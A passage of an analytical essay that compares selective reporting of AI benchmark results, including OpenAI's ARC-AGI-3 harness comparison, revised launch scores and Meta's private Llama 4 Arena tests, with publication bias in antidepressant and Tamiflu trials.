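ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences between effort levels may be chance. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since each of the twelve cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in the foundation's testing policy.

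### What OpenAI's launch table compared

The ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote does not mention that the other two scores came from the standard harness, and the announcement omits Astra's score in that harness, 62.7%.

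The technology news site TNW (2026) repeated the comparison of 99.9% against 7.8% in its launch coverage. It later acknowledged the omission in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. The claim that Astra plays as efficiently as people also depends on the adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize measured this with the adapter at maximum effort.

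Arranging the semi-private scores by model and harness shows what is missing:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The gap in OpenAI's table is 92.1 points. In the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra adds 54.9 points, which can be attributed to the model. Moving Astra to the adapter adds the other 37.2, but this includes a small effect from the change of effort level; with maximum effort in both harnesses, the adapter adds 35.9.

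The model's contribution could be larger with the adapter, but measuring it would require Sol's missing score. OpenAI's July experiment allows a rough guess. On the public games, preserving reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the same settings added 25 points on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 33% and Astra would lead by 67 points. If they multiplied Sol's score by the same factor, Sol would score about 22% and Astra would lead by 77 points.

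Those guesses may be far off. ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones, yet Sol did better on the public games, so results on one set may not carry over to the other. Outsiders cannot check this by running Sol themselves, because they have no access to the semi-private games.

The comparison with Opus 5 changes more. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test that model only at high effort, where it scored 30.2%. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in the standard harness. With the same harness and effort setting, Astra therefore leads by about 25 points, compared with 70 in OpenAI's table.

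### The scores OpenAI revised after launch

OpenAI also changed other numbers in the announcement after publishing it. It posted the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it for reasons it would not disclose, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found changes to five metrics. OpenAI had reversed several of the changes by September 5.

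| Metric | Model | First version | Revised | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (hacking) | Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
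| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. That could explain the coding and medical scores, but not why Fable 5.1 lost nearly ten points in mathematics and then regained them. The FrontierMath percentages are all consistent with a set of 41 problems. If the set was that size, the drop amounted to four problems.

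OpenAI said that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and later went back to 5.5%. But in a footnote, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face, so neither number is a good measure of the product.

The changes did not all favor Astra. The higher HealthBench scores helped Anthropic's models, and a higher ExploitBench score for Sol made Astra's improvement look smaller. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They also noted that Astra's system card does not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less surprised, because the model version, harness and grading often change in the last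 days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score changed before publication. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six results, which fits the announcement's note that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The switch added 1.3 points, much less than the choice of harness did.

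### Whether a neutral harness is fair

OpenAI argued against the standard harness five weeks before Astra's launch. Sol had helped solve open problems in mathematics and had finished a Pokémon game, so its score of 7.8% on simple puzzle games seemed odd. Bigio and Sanders concluded that the harness caused much of the shortfall. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and preserves that reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Restoring that reasoning, together with compaction, nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut output tokens to about a sixth. A test without those features therefore understates what customers get.

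ARC Prize wants all companies to use one interface so that differences between scores are easier to attribute to the models. If every developer could choose its own setup, a high score might reflect clever software around an ordinary model. The standard harness supplies everything a model needs to solve a game, without specifying what it should write down. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to succeed under those conditions.

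François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, took a middle position in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can turn on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could create a parity problem.

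OpenAI has the better argument about what Sol can do. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the test is not quite the same for a model that loses its reasoning after every move. It is also unclear how neutral the standard harness was. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, the harness may have limited Sol more than Opus 5.

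But none of this justifies putting scores from the two harnesses in one row. A customer choosing a product could reasonably compare the models with each company's own settings, and a researcher could compare them in the standard harness, but OpenAI's table makes neither comparison.

Another experiment suggests that Opus 5's 30.2% is also a poor measure of what it can do with better software. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their harness. The harness saved the history of each game to a file that the model could search. The model could also write and run programs, and it produced 734 scripts.

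Strands Agents was promoting its own product, and its comparison with 30.16% is also uneven. Its run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the 55 semi-private ones. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, which would make the result more impressive, but developers can study those games while building a harness. Strands Agents based its setup on PRO-LONG, a research harness from a team that had helped ARC Prize probe the benchmark for weaknesses. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG scores as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the benchmark's human players had no programming tools. The run shows that Opus 5 can solve the public games with enough help, but not how it would compare with Astra if both had the adapter.

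### How closely this resembles an underdosed drug

Some antipsychotic trials gave a rival's drug at a dose too low to work well. Sol's 7.8% has a similar defect, because ARC Prize tested the model without memory it has in normal use. OpenAI had published the July analysis, so it knew how much this mattered, but it still used the 7.8% as Astra's baseline without a warning. It could have added the 62.7%, or noted that the other two scores came from another harness.

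OpenAI also knew how to make an equal comparison. When it tested whether models cause harm while operating a computer, it ran its own models and Anthropic's in the same generic harness and said it did so for fairness.

Unlike the sponsors in the drug trials, OpenAI did not design the weaker test. ARC Prize ran every model, including Astra, in the standard harness. OpenAI took its new model's score from one test and the older models' scores from another. This is like comparing a new drug at full dose with an old drug's result from someone else's low-dose trial. The weakest comparator was also OpenAI's own product. Understating the older models' scores therefore exaggerates OpenAI's progress since Sol as well as its lead over Opus 5, a competitor's model.

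The consequences were also milder than in the antipsychotic trials, where the winner often depended on which company paid. Astra beats both Sol and Opus 5 in the standard harness, so the mismatch between test setups inflated its lead but didn't change the ranking.

Readers could also find the problem on launch day, because ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores, with costs, that day. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but its testing policy gives donors no influence over methods or publication, and it published a result much less flattering than the one OpenAI advertised.

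The mismatched comparison spread even though both scores were published. It appears even in ARC Prize's own *Results* list, which has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, including 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. By November, the list also had Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models.

### How common unequal comparisons are

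A company can avoid this problem by running its competitors' models under the same conditions as its own. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined how often developers do so in a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers reran the models they compared against under one setup in only eight of the reports, and in 22 they took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports.

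The study has some weaknesses. Its reports date from 2020 to 2026, but only two are from 2026. Language models coded the reports, and a script confirmed that their quotations appeared in the text, but no human checked their judgments. The sample also excludes closed commercial models such as Astra. Equal comparisons could be even rarer in commercial launches, because a competitor's closed model is harder to test than an open-weight one and may refuse some questions or have usage restrictions.

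Copying a competitor's published score can be fair. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) points out that it may be better than rerunning the competitor's model in a setup that does not suit it. He worries that a company may give its new model the latest harness and the highest effort setting, then compare it with older scores that competitors obtained under worse conditions. An early example is xAI's February 2025 launch chart for Grok 3, which scored Grok on its most common answer over 64 attempts at each mathematics problem but showed only a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

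Marie found signs of copying in several tables from the week of Astra's launch. Google's method note attributes one of Opus 5's scores to Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI's table repeats three of Anthropic's figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. These differences probably come from the test conditions or the version of the benchmark. Meta was launching a competing model, Muse Spark 1.3, but reported higher scores for both rivals than Anthropic did, so an attempt to make competitors look weak would not explain the differences.

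## Antidepressant trials that were never published

Readers could discover that OpenAI's comparison was unequal because ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores. Selective publication is harder to detect because readers never see the missing results. Oostrom had to estimate how many psychiatric drug trials were missing from her data, but Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former drug reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was able to count unpublished antidepressant trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*.

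### The FDA's files as a list of trials

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use as evidence and file the protocol in advance. After the trial, the company must report the result of the planned analysis and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check it. The company can't easily drop a disappointing trial or replace its primary outcome, because the agency already knows the plan. The FDA's reviews are therefore a nearly complete record of the trials companies ran before approval, but not of those they ran afterwards.

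For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues used paper copies of the reviews that other researchers had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. From the full set of reviews, they extracted every short-term, double-blind comparison of an approved dose with a placebo, a total of 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They then searched databases and reference lists for an article on each trial, asked the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. They counted a trial as unpublished if none of these steps turned up an article.

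### How 51% became 94%

The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, and 24 negative. Turner and colleagues classed the other 12 as questionable, for example because the drug did not beat the placebo on the primary outcome but did well on several others.

| FDA's reading | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's reading | Not published |
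|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. A doctor who read all the journal articles would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive. Missing trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to the increase. If all 51 articles had agreed with the FDA, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Another 11 articles presented unsuccessful trials as successes, which raised the share from 73% to 94%.

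Counting those 11 took some judgment because few articles named a primary outcome, so the researchers used whichever comparison of drug and placebo came first in the results. But nine of the 11 articles left out the disappointing primary result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a favorable one. The count of 23 unpublished trials may be slightly too high, because the researchers excluded articles that covered several trials at once. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

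Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked in the journals. They used Hedges's *g*, which is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation. Across all 12 drugs, *g* was 0.31 in the files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. If patients' results follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.31 means the average patient on the drug did better than 62% of those on the placebo, and a *g* of 0.41 raises that to 66%.

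The FDA's data give an effect of 0.37 for the published trials and 0.15 for the unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials explains roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 increase, and the way the articles reported the published ones explains the remaining 0.04. The increase varied by drug from 11% to 69% and was largest for nefazodone. According to a 2012 reanalysis, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, Prozac had no unpublished trials in this sample, but its effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

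All 12 drugs beat the placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit. Researchers who rely on the journals will therefore make their own trials too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, a trial needs about 95 patients per group. If the true effect is 0.31, a trial of that size has about a 57% chance of detecting it.

An earlier study of the Swedish regulator's files found a similar pattern in 42 trials of five antidepressants. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Andrew Turner, 2015) reports that 19 of the 21 positive trials were each published in a separate article, compared with six of the 21 negative trials.

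### Four newer antidepressants

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The files covered 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) had articles that agreed with the FDA. For the older drugs, a slightly revised count put this at 4 of 37 (11%).

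| Drug | Approved | Trials | Negative trials | Negative trials reported openly | Effect size in files and journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | 2008 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.24 and 0.31 |
| Vilazodone | 2011 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 and 0.28 |
| Levomilnacipran | 2013 | 5 | 1 | 1 | almost equal |
| Vortioxetine | 2013 | 9 | 4 | 4 | almost equal |
| All four | | 30 | 15 | 7 | 0.24 and 0.29 |

Six of the other eight negative trials never appeared in a journal. The last two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that highlighted a significant benefit in their pooled data. That benefit depended on using a method other than the primary one to handle dropouts. When Turner and colleagues pooled the primary results, the effect was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.28. The article reported that neither trial had succeeded on its own, but only on the fifth page of its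 results.

Journal articles overstated the average effect of the newer drugs by 0.05, half as much as for the older ones. The overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those tend to be the doses that had done well in trials. Of the 24 newer trials that were published in a journal in some form, 17 (71%) looked positive in the journals, still well above the 50% in the files.

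All the remaining bias came from the two drugs that the FDA approved first. A company usually has one publication strategy for all its trials of a drug, so the rise from 11% to 47% reflects decisions about four drugs more than it reflects 15 separate choices. With so few drugs, it is hard to say what caused the improvement. Journals' registration rules and a US reporting law took effect in these years, but companies also faced lawsuits over hidden antidepressant data, critical articles such as Turner's, and public rankings of their openness. Every registered trial was published in some form, and the 2022 article lists no registry number for the six trials that were never published, which fits the idea that registration helped. However, two unregistered trials were published, and the unregistered trials may simply have been older.

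### Tamiflu and its missing reports

Outside psychiatry, unpublished data changed reviewers' view of oseltamivir, a flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu and that governments had already bought in bulk. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 flu pandemic. The US health department said the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most such claims to a 2003 meta-analysis of ten trials that Roche had run. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research* (2010).

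Cochrane had relied on that meta-analysis in its 2006 review. In 2009, while updating the review, its researchers asked Roche for the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts that companies write for regulators. These include the protocol, the analysis plan and tables of results, and can run to thousands of pages. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials within days, but it supplied only parts of them, totaling about 3,200 pages. Its reasons for withholding the rest kept changing. At one point it questioned the reviewers' independence, and in April 2011 it told them they already had all the detail they needed.

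At first the reviewers did not know how many trials of Tamiflu existed. Regulators could supply only some of the missing information, since the European Medicines Agency lacked full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials. It had apparently never asked for them.

The reviewers eventually obtained reports from Roche and the European regulator. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, analyzed 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened the time until symptoms eased by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It did not significantly change hospital admissions (a difference of 0.15 percentage points, −0.78 to 0.91). Pneumonia was one percentage point less common with the drug, but nobody had verified those diagnoses, and the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form showed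 no significant effect. For every 22 adults who took Tamiflu as a treatment, one more vomited than on the placebo.

Tamiflu may still help people who are seriously ill. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) recommends it for hospital patients with confirmed flu, because observational studies have consistently linked it to fewer deaths among the severely ill. But doctors choose whom to treat in such studies, so treated patients may differ from the others in ways that affect survival. After the full reports were examined, the randomized trials no longer supported the claim that Tamiflu keeps people out of the hospital.

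When the FDA approved Tamiflu in 1999, it knew of the same trials, concluded that they did not show that the drug reduced complications, and required the label to say so. But other health agencies, including the European regulator, repeated the more favorable claims.

### Whether journals were to blame

Turner and colleagues could not tell from the FDA's files whether companies had submitted their unpublished negative trials to journals and been turned down. In *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, Van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014) followed 472 manuscripts on drug trials submitted to the *BMJ* and seven specialist journals. The journals published 20.9% of the positive trials and 20.5% of the negative ones. Among company-sponsored trials, they published 41% of the positive ones and 37.5% of the negative ones.

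Surveys of researchers also suggest that most of the selection happens before a journal sees the work. In *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, Song, Loke and Hooper (2014) reviewed 54 surveys of researchers with unpublished studies. In the median survey, researchers had never submitted 85% of those studies to a journal. They most often cited a lack of time or interest (33%), while only 6% cited rejection.

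But equal acceptance rates don't prove that editors are impartial. Senn, Berger and Roger (2012), in *Misunderstanding publication bias*, argue that authors who expect editors to dislike negative results will submit only their best negative studies. If those studies are better than the positive ones but editors accept both at the same rate, the editors are holding negative studies to a higher standard. Submissions to an orthopedic journal fit this pattern, since the negative studies were better but no more likely to be published. In Song and colleagues' review, fear of rejection was a more common reason for not publishing (12%) than rejection itself. Van Lent and colleagues found that positive and negative trials didn't differ in size or number of centers, which is some evidence against the argument, but those are crude measures of quality. Six of their eight journals belonged to one publisher,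 and all eight had agreed to let researchers examine their decisions.

Journal editors may share some of the blame for the 23 antidepressant trials that were never published. But their decisions are a poor explanation for the 11 articles that presented unsuccessful trials as successes, because the authors chose which results to submit. Roche also did not give Cochrane the reports it had promised, though no journal was stopping it.

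Neither van Lent and colleagues' study nor Song and colleagues' review shows that companies hold back negative results more often than other researchers do. In van Lent's sample, 57.5% of the manuscripts with any industry involvement were positive, compared with 64.8% of the rest. In Song's review, problems with a sponsor accounted for a median of 9% of unpublished studies, but that figure comes from only four surveys. Companies do have more to gain from a one-sided record, and more control over it. Sismondo describes how publication planners working for a company structure the articles on its trials and steer them into journals.

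### Why the list had to come from outside

Without the FDA's list, the published antidepressant trials would have given little sign that others were missing. A common check for missing trials is a funnel plot, a graph of each trial's effect against its precision, which depends mostly on the trial's size. The results of small trials vary more by chance, so if the unfavorable ones are missing, the graph looks lopsided. The 2012 reanalysis included funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs, and none looked lopsided. The check works best when the missing trials are small, but here they were about as large as the published ones.

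The FDA's list worked because the agency recorded each trial before anyone knew the result. If a company had drawn up the list afterwards, it could have left off the same trials it left out of the journals. A bare list of trials would have been enough to find the 23 that were never published, but Turner and colleagues also needed the planned outcomes and the FDA's verdicts to identify the 11 misleading articles. They needed access to the files as well, and their comparison came out 20 years after the FDA approved the first of the drugs.

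For most AI model launches, no outsider has such a list, so nobody can repeat Turner's calculation. Benchmarks that an outside organization runs itself can be an exception, because the organization has a record of every model version it tested.

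## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: private versions and published scores

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Academic researchers launched it in 2023. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rating for a version of its Llama 4 model that it did not release. Researchers then reported that Meta had tested 27 versions on the site under code names.

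### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also works for chess and other games. If two models have ratings R<sub>i</sub> and R<sub>j</sub>, the probability that model i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>)

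A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. The method adjusts for each opponent's strength, so it can compare two models that never met as long as they faced some of the same opponents.

The leading models are often only a few points apart. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking for November 16–22, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth with 1511. The model in 22nd place had 1488. A 20-point bias in favor of the fourth model would move it to the top.

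### The version Meta promoted and the one it released

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model on April 5, 2025. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, announced in a post excerpted by Willison (2025) that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on Arena. That rating put it in second place. The Maverick model that people could download was a different one, and only the word "experimental" in his claim hinted at this.

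Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse elsewhere than on Arena. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than other models' and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, so style explained part of its high ranking.

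Arena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The gap may have been smaller than the rank suggests, because many models had similar ratings. A low rank on Arena also did not prove that a model was bad, since some older systems ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on outside services that were still setting up the model. Setup problems could explain some poor results elsewhere, but not why Meta had promoted the rating of a different version.

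In a podcast interview that Willison quoted on May 1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of Arena. He said the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He gave this as a reason to distrust such benchmarks, although Meta had used the tuned version's rating to promote the launch.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes further than Zuckerberg's account because it suggests that benchmarks other than Arena were affected. But LeCun may have been repeating what colleagues told him, since The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like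 me what to do* reports that he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. On at least one benchmark, the science test GPQA, Epoch AI's own score for the released Maverick was close to Meta's.

### Counting the private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated how developers used Arena before their launches. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. The paper discloses that the study began after Arena seemed to show voters one of Cohere's models less often than competing models.

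The researchers assembled records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. These records do not include private tests, which Arena appears to remove before releasing its data. To find the private tests, the researchers ran a script on the website about 150 times a day from January to March 2025. The script asked each pair of anonymous models for their names. Arena discards votes when a response reveals a model's identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

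Twenty-seven of the anonymous models generated responses identifying them as Meta's. The researchers also attributed ten private models to Google and seven to Amazon, but found none from a university. They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images.

Asking a model who made it is an imperfect method. Some of Arena's own experimental systems gave OpenAI or Google as their maker, and the researchers could not identify 14 other private models. The period they studied also included the weeks before Llama 4's launch, when Meta had more reason than usual to run tests.

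A conference abstract for *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one developer testing 27 private versions before a model appeared publicly in second place. This fits the Llama 4 case, but the researchers never saw the private versions' ratings. They could not tell how much better the promoted version did than the others, or whether all 27 were candidates for the same product.

### How much luck the best of 27 ratings contains

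Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the highest rating. Each rating is the version's true strength plus a random error that depends on which people happened to vote. The highest rating probably belongs to a version that was lucky with its voters.

Singh and colleagues prove that this bias exists whenever the ratings vary at all. Let F(x) be the probability that one rating is at most x. The probability that all N ratings are at most x is F(x)<sup>N</sup>, which is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) is between 0 and 1. The best rating is therefore higher on average than a single one, and the difference is

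E[best] − E[single] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)<sup>N</sup>) dx

If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest rating would exceed the true one by an average of 0.56σ for two versions, 1.54σ for ten, 2.00σ for 27 and 2.25σ for 50. With σ at 10 points, the average excess would be about 20 points for 27 versions and only 2 or 3 points more for 50.

Ten points is a realistic error for a new model. Against evenly matched opponents, σ is roughly 350 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

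A developer's versions usually differ in quality, however, and choosing the best one is a sensible use of a benchmark. Suppose the versions' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the highest of 27 will be about 45 points above the average. About 36 of those points reflect a better model, and the other 9 are luck. If the developer releases that version, users get most of the advertised improvement.

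More votes would reduce the 9 points due to luck, but they would not have fixed the problem with Maverick, because the 1417 rating, however accurate, belonged to an experimental version that Meta did not release.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing, using versions with an average rating of 1200. Their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The gain depends mainly on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

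They then tried private testing on Arena itself by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. A developer could still publish the higher rating, which would add about 6 points on average with two identical entries.

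Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received scores of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the second version. Choosing that version would have been legitimate if Cohere had then released it.

### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena disputed most of the paper's claims. It said the 100-point gain came from an arbitrary assumption about variation and had nothing to do with real Arena data. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model and did not distinguish between choosing a better version and being lucky. The published paper describes a simulation that does use Bradley–Terry, so the researchers probably revised it after this criticism and left the old number in one passage.

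Arena simulated 50 tests of identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, and found a gain of about 11 points. The formula above gives about 14, and somewhat less once ties are included, so Arena's figure is plausible. The gain shrinks as the chosen version collects new votes, and combining another 3,000 with the first 3,000 halves it.

Arena is right that luck alone cannot produce gains of 50 or 100 points under these conditions. But 11 points is more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in the November 2026 ranking.

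Arena also replied to these claims:

- **Identical models received different ratings.** Arena said the difference was within the margin of error, which the researchers had left out. The published paper includes it. The difference is noise, as Arena says, but a developer that can choose among several ratings benefits from noise.
- **Large developers got special treatment.** Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Cohere's researchers say they learned only in late 2024 that some developers were testing several versions at once. Arena promised to state in future that everyone could do so, which suggests that the earlier policy was not explicit.
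- **Open models received only 8.8% of the data.** Arena put their share at 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together, so the disagreement is mostly about definitions.
- **Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112%.** Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment shows that such data helps with similar questions, but not how much it would raise an Arena rating.

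Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard, except those that will be released within two weeks. For those, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Under these rules, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick to keep it on the leaderboard.

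Arena now also labels a privately tested model's rating "preliminary" until it has enough new votes after release. In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised to do this only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current policy covers any number of versions but does not specify how many votes are enough. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, compared with 47 on its official list.

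Arena did not adopt the paper's main recommendations, which were to publish every private version's score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Developers may still test several versions, and Arena still sends the results only to them.

### Benchmarks missing from launch announcements

Launch announcements can also omit scores. Astra's, for example, did not include its 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. To show that developers tend to leave out weak results, researchers would have to count the benchmarks missing from many launch announcements and find out how the models perform on them.

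*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a low-cost daily test of AI models, warns that developers can publish their strong results and withhold weak ones. It does not count how often this happens, and its example is a dispute over a published score rather than a withheld one. Google reported that a Gemini model scored 71.8% on a knowledge test, while outside researchers reported 65.2%.

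A larger study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It did not look for missing benchmark scores, but it found that about 75% of the models had sections on safety and 21% had a policy on acceptable use. The amount of safety information depended on the developer and had almost no relation to a model's popularity.

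Neither study establishes that developers tend to omit benchmarks on which their models are weak. Developers sometimes do publish disappointing results. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports a lower FrontierCode score than the previous model's.

Researchers could test the idea by running a new model on the benchmarks that its developer reported at the previous launch but left out of this one. Smaller gains on the omitted benchmarks than on the reported ones would suggest that weak results influenced the choice. The researchers would have to exclude benchmarks that nearly every leading model now solves, because a developer may drop those for being too easy. They would also miss any benchmark the developer ran but never reported.

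### What outsiders can find out about private tests

Arena, like the FDA, has a record of tests that companies never published. Turner and colleagues could read the FDA's files, but Singh and colleagues had no such access to Arena's records. Their script could count private versions but could not recover the ratings those versions received.

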